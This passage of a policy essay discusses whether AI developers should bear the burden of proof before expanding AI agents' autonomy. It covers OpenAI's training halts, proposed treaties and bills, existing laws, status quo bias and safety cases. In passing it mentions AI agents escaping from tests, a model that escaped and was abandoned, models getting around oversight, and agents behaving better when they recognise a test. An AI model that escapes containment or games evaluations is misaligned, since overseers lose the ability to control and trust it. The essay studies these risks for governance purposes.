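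OpenAI has since begun to introduce safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes a safety review before a model moves from confined research to internal use and then to release. This adds a checkpoint when agents start to help with the company's own work. The Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, overseen by the board committee, so the reviewers are still inside the company.

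### Whether OpenAI bore a burden of proof

The halts differed in how much outsiders could learn before OpenAI lifted them.

| Work halted | Condition for resuming | Resumed | Condition published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models for release | Stronger research security and wider monitoring | After two weeks | 18 August |
| Largest planned run | The same, plus evidence of alignment from smaller runs | 28 August | 18 August |
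| Training and tool use of the most capable models | Repair of the flaws found by attacking agents | 1 October | 23 October |

OpenAI bore part of a burden of proof, since it had to produce evidence and the work waited until it did. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, Altman presented the August pause as keeping a commitment to step in when capabilities outpace safety. The company also sometimes reached an unwelcome answer, as when it abandoned the model that had escaped in September. The August pause held back work less than the word "pause" suggests, because extra work on other models made up for most of the computing power that Astra experiments lost that month.

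OpenAI could resume training once it was satisfied with its own fixes, so it did not bear the risk that someone else would find its evidence inadequate. Cruise could have restarted its driverless cars in Texas on the same terms after it stopped them in 2023, but in California it needed the regulator's agreement.

Even if OpenAI judged its own evidence honestly, a company that bears only part of the harm will tend to lift a halt too early. It can also end a halt by lowering the standard, and outsiders can't tell that from meeting the standard unless the company published the condition beforehand. The August conditions were public before the large run restarted, but OpenAI had described them too generally for outsiders to check whether it had met them.

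The framework also allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI decides whether it has met these conditions.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, does not close the gap either. It applies to models OpenAI has released, and to internal ones only in some cases, where the risk comes from models getting around oversight. The models that prompted the halts in July and September were mostly internal research models, and it was up to OpenAI whether to run them, or others like them, again.

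## Proposals to require permission by law or treaty

When OpenAI resumed training its most capable models in October 2026, nobody outside the company had the power to stop it. A law or treaty could give an outsider that power. Scientists, campaigners and legislators have drafted such rules, but the laws governments have adopted so far mostly require companies to publish information and let them decide whether to proceed.

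### Red lines

In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, signed a statement in Beijing calling for a red line against AI improving itself without explicit human approval. Improvement included building a new system of similar or greater ability. The statement put the burden on developers to demonstrate convincingly, by experiment, quantitative guarantee or mathematical proof, that their systems would not cross the line.

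This rule withholds permission by default and sets a demanding standard of proof, but it doesn't specify who decides whether that standard has been met. The human approver could be an engineer at the company, and someone who approved every request would still satisfy the rule's wording.

The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025 and since supported by more than 300 prominent figures, wanted governments to make the judgment. Their press release cites the agreements on biological weapons and human cloning as precedents for prohibitions backed by enforcement.

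A month later, a public statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development* reported more than 850 public figures among the early signatories, and tens of thousands of people have signed since. The signatories would lift the prohibition only once there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it.

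Requiring scientific consensus sets a very high standard of proof, because a company could pass every available test and still face a dissenting minority of scientists. Public support is a form of consent by the people who would bear the risk. But the statement concerns the end product, so a company could let agents do nearly all its research and deny that it was building superintelligence.

### A draft treaty

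The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think superintelligence would probably cause human extinction, has worked out what a prohibition would involve. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would control training by the number of arithmetic operations a run uses:

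- Above 10^24 operations, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer needs the coalition's approval and must accept monitoring.
- Below 10^22, no permission is necessary.

The upper limit is low enough that the treaty would forbid training an equivalent of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. People could still use existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms keep making it possible to train more capable models with the same number of operations.

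The coalition would enforce the limits by finding and monitoring AI chips. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more computing power in one place than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Those chips cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. If each does roughly 10^15 operations a second and is busy half the time, the 16 would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 operations, where training starts to need approval, and about four years to reach 10^24, where it is banned. A hidden cluster would need many more chips to get near the ban quickly.

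Limits on computing power do not measure autonomy, so under these thresholds alone, an agent could launch thousands of small training runs that no person had reviewed. Scher and colleagues also propose to ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, which would cover much of the work that companies now give to agents. They aim to stop progress before AI can automate AI research. Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research work by August 2026, so it is already too late to achieve part of that aim.

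An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the treaty and could change it. The council would have to be satisfied that superintelligence could be developed without risking catastrophe, which Scher and colleagues think might take decades. They admit that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, end the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also admit that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it.

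### The bill to ban superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which combines a permanent ban with a temporary halt. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or can easily be modified to do so. It also includes any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could lose its right to exist.

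The halt covers advanced AI in general. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version applies to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, ten times the limit in MIRI's draft. Until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules in place, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one. After that, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would need government authorization to develop these models and government approval to deploy them.

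In a statement in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar says the bill would also immediately halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans".

During the halt, the developer has no burden of proof, because no evidence it could offer would end the halt. The halt ends only when the government finishes its own work. If Congress did not fund the department, or the department took years to write its rules, the halt would continue however safe a particular project was. The biologists at Asilomar avoided this problem by setting conditions that researchers could satisfy. A ban on modifying covered systems would also seem to stop a developer from retraining a model to correct bad behaviour, unless the law made an exception.

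Opponents also object to the definitions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The complaint is plausible because the definition refers to matching human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, and the best models now match people at many kinds of mental work. Lawmakers could address it by narrowing the definition, but they would then have to specify which tasks a system must do better than people, and by how much.

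Some people who build these systems support the bill. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". It also gives the bill poor odds of passing a Republican Congress.

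Since then, Democrats have won both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto from President Trump would take two-thirds of each house, so a bill this sweeping would still need many Republican votes.

### Milder bills

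Other bills would not require permission. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her version would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. It would also override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not yet agreed to the changes. According to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026), three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, have introduced an Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have the power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, so deployment would be allowed unless the government stopped it.

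Disclosure and audits would still help an outsider who wanted to show that an expansion of autonomy was dangerous, because the outsider would no longer need a company's invitation to see the evidence. The company would continue the expansion while the outsider made the case.

Researchers have also proposed a graduated scheme for training runs, in which a developer would at first only have to give notice, later assess the risks, and eventually obtain approval before starting. Giving notice takes little effort and lets the government know what is happening. Risk assessment requires the developer to produce evidence, but only the approval stage blocks a run if that evidence is weak. A government could adopt the stages in order while it hired people able to judge the assessments, and so avoid both a halt of unknown length and a queue of unread applications. However, the early stages may last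 too long. The 1976 chemicals law required notice but not testing for forty years.

### What world leaders asked for

On 21 September 2026, a group of 22 political leaders called for stronger control of the most advanced AI (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They want companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks, and they want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask United Nations members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds.

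The leaders did not ask for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that their statement is not binding and sets no thresholds. The testing it demands would come too late for internal research, because a company can use a model to build the next one long before it deploys either. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

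A week later, Brakel (2026) asked for more in *We must pressure AI companies*, written for the Future of Life Institute. He called on countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe, a demand he credited to Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief. He also called on governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future deal between the United States and China, and not to shield the companies from liability. His proposal puts the burden on whoever wants the limit lifted, but it relies on political pressure and doesn't say who would decide whether the burden has been met.

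| Proposal | What it would forbid | Who could lift the ban | What they would need to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing red line, 2024 | AI improving itself without human approval | Any approving human | A convincing demonstration by the developer |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Nobody named | Scientific consensus and public support |
| MIRI draft treaty | Training above 10^24 operations, and some research | A council led by the United States and China | That superintelligence can be built without catastrophe |
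| Sanders–Casar bill, 2026 | Superintelligence, and for a time all training of advanced systems | Congress for the first, a new department for the second | Rules that the department has yet to write |
| World leaders, 2026 | Nothing | Not applicable | Tests before deployment |
| Brakel, 2026 | Unrestricted recursive self-improvement | Nobody named | Research that makes it safe |

### Laws already passed

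The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached, or will reach, 10^25 training operations. It must then assess and reduce the model's systemic risks and report serious incidents. But the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service, when AI agents do much of their work on new models.

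The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, goes further. Signatories promise to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they have found its systemic risks acceptable. This is a default-off rule that covers development. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, while Meta refused. However, each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and is the first to judge whether it has met them. The Commission can dispute the result, but companies do not have to wait for its approval before going ahead.

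California comes closest to regulating internal use directly. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how they review those risks before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company, and how they handle a model that gets around oversight. They must also submit summaries of their risk assessments for internal use to the state, normally every three months.

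A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. California could therefore enforce a rule that no agent may launch a training run until a safety case has been approved, if a company put that rule in its framework. But the company can rewrite the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Companies also have no reason to put a strict promise in the document the state enforces when they can put it in a voluntary policy. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, is separate from its Preparedness Framework and covers less of its internal work.

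New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators first passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act close to California's law. The amended act requires developers to publish a framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Even under the original ban, the state would have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable.

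At the federal level, The Standard reports that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes a June 2026 order that lets developers voluntarily share models with the government before release. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor who can read internal records would help with the problem of who holds the evidence, but the accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court.

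| Rule | Status | Duty before a company gives its internal agents more autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | None specific to internal research on an unreleased model |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Find the systemic risks acceptable, by its own criteria |
| California | In force | Follow the review process it has published |
| New York | From January 2027 | Much as in California |
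| White House accord | Voluntary | Keep up internal controls, with an outside auditor |

California and the EU code therefore make the developer responsible for producing some of the evidence before internal use. None of these rules makes the developer wait for someone else to accept that evidence.

### Permission by default

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, has defended the opposite rule for more than a decade. In *Permissionless Innovation*, first published in 2014, he argues that people should be free to try new technologies unless critics can make a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm, and that any problems that arise can be dealt with afterwards.

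Thierer opposes such requirements for several reasons. He argues that people can imagine a terrible outcome for any new technology, and that a society that bases policy on its worst fears will never discover the technology's benefits. Inventors learn by trying things, so a rule that requires proof before trials also prevents the trials that would supply the proof. In his view, courts and regulators can already respond to harms through negligence lawsuits, product recalls and fraud laws. He also argues that licensing favours large companies that can afford to apply, which then have an interest in keeping the requirement. Thierer has warned that governments could enforce global limits on computing only through intrusive surveillance, and the chip inspections in MIRI's draft are an example.

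The history of medicines and driverless cars supports part of this argument. Stricter approval deprived patients of some useful drugs, and Waymo gathered much of its safety evidence in Arizona, where it needed less permission. But Arizona could correct its mistake with Uber because everyone could see that a car had killed someone. Remedies after the fact work only if outsiders can see the harm, trace it to its cause and still put it right. Outsiders might never see a distorted experiment inside an AI company, and a lawsuit would not bring back a model that had escaped.

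Thierer's rule makes an exception for a compelling case of serious harm, so the dispute is partly over the standard of proof. Since the break-ins of July 2026, his critics can point to real cases of agents escaping from tests. He can answer that the companies found and fixed the flaws without a licensing law.

### A ban on handing over control

Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, wants a much narrower prohibition. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he distinguishes two kinds of recursion. In *weak recursion*, a technology is an important input into making more and better versions of itself, as when railways carried materials for new railways or engineers use software to write software. In *strong recursion*, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own. Ball believes this has never happened.

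He thinks that letting AI control the development of its successors without practical human oversight is a bad idea, and he supports laws to prevent it worldwide. But he opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI. Weak recursion could produce new medicines and materials, and AI companies rely on AI to monitor agents, secure their systems and do safety research. Without that help, he argues, making AI safe would be far harder and perhaps impossible.

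Ball accepts that METR's study of Anthropic is good evidence of weak recursion. But the study measured progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people did most of the specifying. He adds that METR ruled out growth in the computing power used for training as the cause of the speed-up, but companies have also greatly increased the computing power they use to run the models that do much of the research work. He thinks the amount of capital companies can raise limits the speed-up. He still thinks weak recursion makes the most capable systems riskier, so he supports embedded evaluators, audits and the disclosure of incidents.

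Ball's distinction is useful because it targets the step that worries people most, an agent choosing what its successor will be like, without restricting coding assistants. But a company can move gradually from one kind of recursion to the other. People may set the goals this year, choose among goals that agents suggest next year, and later accept nearly every suggestion. Ball wants humans to have real rather than nominal control, but the evidence of whether they have it is in the company's own records.

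How much his ban achieved would therefore depend on the default. If a regulator had to prove that people had lost practical control, it might succeed only after control was gone. If the company had to show, before each step towards strong recursion, that people could still understand and overrule the agents' choices, the law would prohibit only those few steps by default and allow everything else, which a regulator with a small staff might be able to manage.

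### Losing ground to rivals

Companies and governments worry that a careful developer will lose to a careless one. Anthropic gave this reason for dropping its pledge to pause, and critics of the Sanders–Casar bill say slowing American development would weaken the country against China. If China then built the dangerous system anyway, the United States would have given up its lead without making anyone safer.

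Scher and colleagues agree with much of this. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so they insist on a treaty. A milder rule could also reduce the American lead. Suppose a law required a 60-day review of each new model before it could help build the next. If the law bound only American companies and development stopped completely during each review, three reviews would use up a 180-day lead. But if researchers used older models to prepare the next training run during the review, each review would delay development by much less than 60 days.

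The objection is strong against a long halt in one country and weaker against a short review. It is weaker still for rivalry between companies in one country, because a national law binds them all. Rivalry between states remains, and the Chinese and American officials who met in September 2026 discussed only a channel for communicating about AI concerns. A default-off treaty would need far more, because each side would have to show the other that it was not secretly training models.

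### The constitutional objection

In the United States, opponents can also argue that requiring a licence for AI research violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are most hostile to *prior restraint*, in which people may not speak until the government approves what they want to communicate. The leading case on the burden of proof is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's board of censors. Maryland convicted him, although it admitted that the board would have licensed the film.

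The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction. It held that a censor who wants to stop a film must go to court and prove that the Constitution does not protect it. The censor may hold the film back only briefly before going to court, and the court must decide promptly. If the same rule applied to AI research, a default-off regime would be unconstitutional, and a regulator could pause an expansion of autonomy only briefly before having to prove that it was dangerous.

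Whether *Freedman* applies to internal AI research depends on whether the law restricts communication, which it arguably would. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Requiring a licence to publish a model's weights or a research paper would be quite similar to film censorship. MIRI's draft is vulnerable to this objection because it would restrict research on algorithms, presumably including some that scientists do with little more than a computer and a publisher. A treaty would not avoid the problem, since the Supreme Court does not let treaties override the Bill of Rights.

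A rule about agents launching training runs is different because the company is operating machines on its own premises and the government's concern is what the resulting system can do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld limits on a program that unlocked copy-protected films, because the law targeted what the program did. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a city may require permits for large gatherings in its parks without following *Freedman*, since the permits did not depend on what people planned to say. Companies already need the FDA's permission to start a clinical trial, which is also research, and courts do not treat that as censorship.

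No court has ruled on a licence for internal AI research, and judges are still working out how speech law applies to AI. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Legislators could reduce the risk that a licensing law violates speech protections by regulating AI agents' permissions and the size of training runs, but not the subject of the research or its publication. They could also let a company that is refused permission appeal quickly to a court, which would protect it from a slow or hostile regulator while keeping the burden of proof on the company.

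## Whether a default-off rule is only status quo bias

A default-off law for AI autonomy could survive in court and still be a mistake. People may want to keep AI agents at their present level of autonomy only because it is the present level. Psychologists have found this kind of preference and call it *status quo bias*. Cass Sunstein thought that supporters of precaution overlook the risks of refusing new things, and this bias could be one cause. If a default-off rule has no better support than status quo bias, there is no good reason to make the developer carry the burden of proof.

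### Experiments on keeping things as they are

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a questionnaire of imaginary decisions. In one, a commission divides its budget between safer cars and safer highways. All the students saw four possible divisions, and some also learned which one the commission currently used. Among students without that information, 18% chose to spend 70% of the budget on cars, compared with 52% of those who learned that the commission was already doing so.

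The effect varied between questions, so the economists pooled the answers and estimated a general relationship:

share choosing an option when it is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × share choosing it otherwise

Making an option the status quo raises the share of students who choose it from 50% to about 59%. A 90% share rises only to about 92%, so the bias matters most for options that few people would otherwise prefer.

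The students had no money at stake, but people also favour arrangements they actually live with. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of two groups of California electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. About 60% of the customers with reliable power preferred to keep their service and rates, and so did 58% of those with unreliable power. In each group, fewer than 6% wanted what the other group had.

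In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the 1988 questions online with two samples of just over 300 Americans, after publishing their plans. The bias reappeared in the questions about the safety budget, investments and college jobs, but there was little sign of it in the question about the colour of a new car. They point out that changing the colour is free and has a certain result, whereas someone offered a new job may expect drawbacks that the question did not mention. Some of the apparent bias may therefore be reasonable caution. Giving agents more autonomy is more like changing jobs than changing a car's colour, because nobody knows all the consequences beforehand.

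### Harm from acting and harm from not acting

Some psychologists think people mainly dislike causing harm by acting, and favour the status quo because keeping it usually requires no action. *Omission bias* is the tendency to prefer harm from inaction to an equal or smaller harm from action.

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked 53 students to imagine a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevents it but has side effects that kill some children. Vaccination saves lives on balance if the side effects kill fewer than 10 in 10,000. When asked how many deaths per 10,000 from the vaccine the government should tolerate in a compulsory programme, 23% of the students said none, and only 9% said 9 or 10. When the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the disease anyway, 47% accepted 9.

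In a second experiment, students deciding for their own child accepted about 5.5 vaccine deaths per 10,000 on average. The figure fell to about 4.4 when they learned that the vaccine endangered only a small group of children, whom no available test could identify. The overall risk was the same. A similar unknown about the disease made no significant difference. A regulator with the same habit would treat gaps in the evidence about AI agents as a reason to refuse permission but ignore gaps in the evidence about the harm of waiting.

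The evidence for omission bias is less consistent than that for status quo bias. *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, a page in FORRT's replication database, lists a successful 2020 replication of a related experiment on moral judgment, with 313 participants. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021) combined 21 samples and found a moderate effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was stronger for moral judgments and blame than for decisions, and there was some indication that journals had favoured positive results.

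Whether omission bias affects vaccination choices is disputed. Connolly and Reb found in 2003 that the wish to avoid regret led some people to favour a vaccine and others to oppose it, and that few explained their choice by the difference between acting and not acting. They saw no convincing evidence that a general omission bias matters much for vaccination. *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, by Baron and Ritov, reviews these doubts, including suggestions that people sometimes prefer to act. The stronger result on blame may matter most for regulators, since an official who approves a harmful expansion can expect more blame than one who delays a useful one.

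### The reversal test

These experiments show that the bias is common, but not whether it explains a particular person's opposition to a particular change. The philosophers Bostrom and Ord proposed a test for that, using the example of a safe treatment that would make people more intelligent. Many people think the treatment's consequences would be bad overall, and most of them would also think it bad to make people less intelligent. Anyone who holds both views must believe that human intelligence happens to be at the best level, or at least better than any level close to it.

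A quantity that can take many values is best at only a few of them, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if its present value were one of those few. Under the *reversal test*, anyone who opposes both raising and lowering the quantity therefore has to explain why its present value is so good. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias. The test is itself a rule about the burden of proof, and it places the burden on those who defend the present state.

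Bostrom and Ord accept several ways of meeting this burden:

- Some process may have pushed the quantity towards its best value. Evolution has probably done this for the size of the human heart relative to the body.
- Changing may cost more than the new state is worth. The metric system is better than American units, but that doesn't settle whether the United States should switch.
- The possible losses from a change may outweigh the possible gains. Uncertainty alone is not enough, because the results could also be better than anyone expects.

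A person can also pass by preferring a change in the opposite direction. The philosopher Michael Sandel opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should be open to the children they happen to get. He seems to think parents already have too much influence over their children's traits, so he isn't defending the present level.

The *double reversal test* is meant for people who object to the burdens or risks of changing. Suppose a poison in the water supply is about to damage everyone's brain slightly, and a permanent treatment would raise intelligence just enough to compensate. Most people would accept the treatment. Years later the poison is disappearing, and people will become more intelligent than they ever were unless someone intervenes. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent this. Since the outcome is the same as if people had taken the treatment without any poisoning,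 Bostrom and Ord conclude that there is a strong case for the treatment even without the poison.

### Opposition to more AI autonomy

Someone who opposes giving AI agents more autonomy should therefore say whether it would be better to give them less than they have now. Many would say yes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would ban much of the research that agents already do. OpenAI also judged that less autonomy was better, at least for a time, when it cut its agents' internet access. They may be wrong about the danger, but status quo bias does not explain their view.

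The test is harder to pass for people who accept today's level of AI autonomy but object to the next step. They could argue that companies have found the right level by trial and error, withdrawing permissions that caused trouble. This argument is weak because, just as evolution doesn't select for human happiness, competition doesn't select for the right level of autonomy. It rewards companies for speed, and they bear only part of the harm.

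Defenders of a default-off rule could also point to how hard it is to go back. People cannot quickly start reading all the code that agents now write, so a company might reasonably keep a permission that it should not have granted. This explains why defenders don't want less autonomy, but they still need another reason to oppose more.

Their best reason is that autonomy consists of separate permissions, rather than varying smoothly like height, and some of those permissions remove the last human check on a type of work. Letting agents launch training runs up to a certain size is a different kind of step from letting them choose what a successor learns. A person can support every permission that leaves a researcher able to notice and correct a mistake, and oppose the first one that doesn't. On that view, the present level is best only if it is at that boundary, which people can check.

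The double reversal test has less force here. Suppose a company cuts off its agents' internet access after a security failure, and makes up for the lost work by letting them launch small training runs without review. When it restores internet access, the agents will have more autonomy than before the failure. A critic could sensibly want to withdraw the permission for training runs then, because that only requires changing an access setting, not poisoning the water as in the test's original example. A critic could also have good reason to keep the permission, since the company would by then have months of evidence about those runs.

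A default-off rule does not require anyone to believe that today's level of autonomy is best. A regulator may expect an expansion to do more good than harm and still want to see the evidence first. There is much stronger reason to suspect bias in a rule that examines new permissions but leaves similar old ones alone, as American law did when it exempted 62,000 chemicals already in use.

### The value of waiting

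Another reason to treat the two directions differently is that some mistakes are easier to correct than others. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument about developing wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A landowner who leaves a valley wild can still build on it next year, but one who builds can't get the wild valley back. If the landowner expects to learn more about the valley's value, waiting has an extra benefit, now usually called *option value*. This benefit exists even if the landowner doesn't mind taking risks.

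The earlier figures can show how this works for AI agents. Suppose an expansion brings a benefit of 1 in each of two six-month periods, and the possible harm is 1,000. The probability of harm in each period is either 0.01% or 1%, and the regulator is 95% confident in the lower figure. As before, a period is worth 0.9 if the lower figure is right and −9 if the higher one is, so the average is:

0.95 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.405

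Judged one period at a time, the expansion should go ahead. Suppose tests during the first six months will show which figure is right. A regulator who waits gains nothing at first, but then allows the expansion only if it is safe enough, which is worth 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 on average.

| Decision | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow now, with no way to withdraw permission | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.81 |
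| Wait, then decide after the tests | 0 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| Allow now, and withdraw permission if the tests are bad | 0.405 | 0.855 | 1.26 |

If the permission can't be withdrawn, waiting is better by 0.045, even though the expansion looks worthwhile in each period. Waiting gives up an expected gain of 0.405 but avoids a 5% risk of being stuck with a loss of 9, which is an expected loss of 0.45. Option value therefore makes the standard of proof stricter. The 91% confidence calculated earlier would be enough if no further evidence were coming, but with the tests under way, the requirement rises to just over 95%.

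The last row shows that waiting is a mistake if the regulator can withdraw permission in time. Waiting has option value when the *permission* is hard to take back. Irreversible harm does not create option value by itself, because the calculation already counts that harm in the 1,000. OpenAI showed in 2026 that a company can remove agents' internet access quickly. Undoing agents' choices about a successor's training data would be much harder after the company has built its products and its next models on that successor. The argument from option value therefore supports a stricter rule for such choices than for internet access.

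Waiting also has to produce evidence. If the regulator learns nothing in the first six months, waiting loses 0.405. If the tests never reject a safe agent but miss some dangerous ones, they must catch more than 90% of the dangerous ones for waiting to be the better choice here. That is hard to achieve with agents that may behave better when they recognise a test. Some evidence may come only from use, in which case a small trial that the company can stop is better than waiting or full permission.

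### When delay is irreversible too

Supporters of faster expansion can reply that waiting also closes off options. A patient who dies of a disease that automated research might have cured gains nothing when the regulator approves the research six months later. A country that loses its technical lead may not recover it. Bostrom and Ord make a similar point about greater intelligence, which might create new risks but could also help people deal with pandemics and with threats that nobody yet understands.

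This reply can easily change the result. Waiting was better by only 0.045, so a 1% chance that the delay permanently loses something worth 5 would make allowing the expansion the better choice. The argument for waiting is stronger if the regulator is less confident that the agents are safe. At 92% confidence, waiting is worth about 0.83 and allowing the expansion about 0.22, so the expected loss from the delay would have to exceed 0.6 to change the decision.

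Both sides therefore have to estimate how large their possible losses are and how likely. For a short review, the possible loss is limited to what happens during those months, such as a rival gaining a lead that it then keeps. The argument against delay grows stronger each time a regulator extends the review, because each extension adds to the possible loss and later ones may produce little new evidence.

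### Which status quo?

So far, "status quo" has meant today's level of autonomy. Bostrom and Ord point out that the term can also mean whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. The two meanings lead to different choices in their poisoning example, and they do for AI too. If the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads kept rising as it did in the six months to August 2026, it would reach about half by February 2027. A default-off rule therefore looks like keeping things as they are to someone who takes the current level as the status quo, but like a sudden stop to someone who takes the rate of increase as the status quo.

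People who think of the status quo as a level are therefore likely to be biased towards a default-off rule, and people who think of it as a rate of increase are likely to be biased against one. Company staff and investors, who have planned for continued growth, probably think of the rate. The reversal test also applies to the rate, since anyone who opposes slowing the increase should say whether a faster one would be better. Many AI developers would say yes and so pass the test. People who want a slower increase also pass it.

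The effect of omission bias depends on who has to act. Ritov and Baron report other experiments in which people had to act to keep the status quo, and there the difference between acting and not acting mattered more than preserving the status quo. Without a law, legislators who do nothing let autonomy increase, and they may feel less responsible for the resulting harm than for harm their own law might do. Once a default-off law is in force, an official has to act to approve each expansion, so the same bias favours refusal. The bias may therefore help developers until the law passes and hinder them afterwards.

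The choice of baseline also affects what people consider moderate. Samuelson and Zeckhauser asked students to act as a water commissioner dividing scarce water between a town and its farmers. Students told that the previous commissioner had given the town 100,000 acre-feet in an earlier drought gave it 153,000 on average, while those told 300,000 gave it an average of 200,000. A regulator who starts from the permissions agents have when a law takes effect may be influenced in the same way, and companies that expect this have a reason to expand autonomy before then.

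Legislators can reduce the problem by fixing the baseline in advance. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration uses a fixed earlier period as its baseline, so a fast pace does not become normal merely by lasting. A law could list the permissions that need a safety case, such as launching large training runs without review, and apply the requirement to agents that already have them. Companies could keep those permissions for a fixed period while they prepared their evidence, and would lose them if the evidence was not good enough by the end.

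## What a developer could realistically prove

A company that had to justify its agents' permissions by a deadline would need evidence that could persuade a sceptical judge. OpenAI's guidelines for training runs, like several other proposals, call for a safety case. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and makers of aircraft, cars and health technology later adopted them too.

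In a safety case, the developer makes a claim about one system in one setting, divides it into smaller claims, and explains why these are enough to support it. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as test results or incident records. The developer also states the limits of the case, including the versions and dates it covers and any remaining doubts. Safety engineers use the word *defeater* for a doubt that would overturn the argument if correct.

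### A case for one expansion

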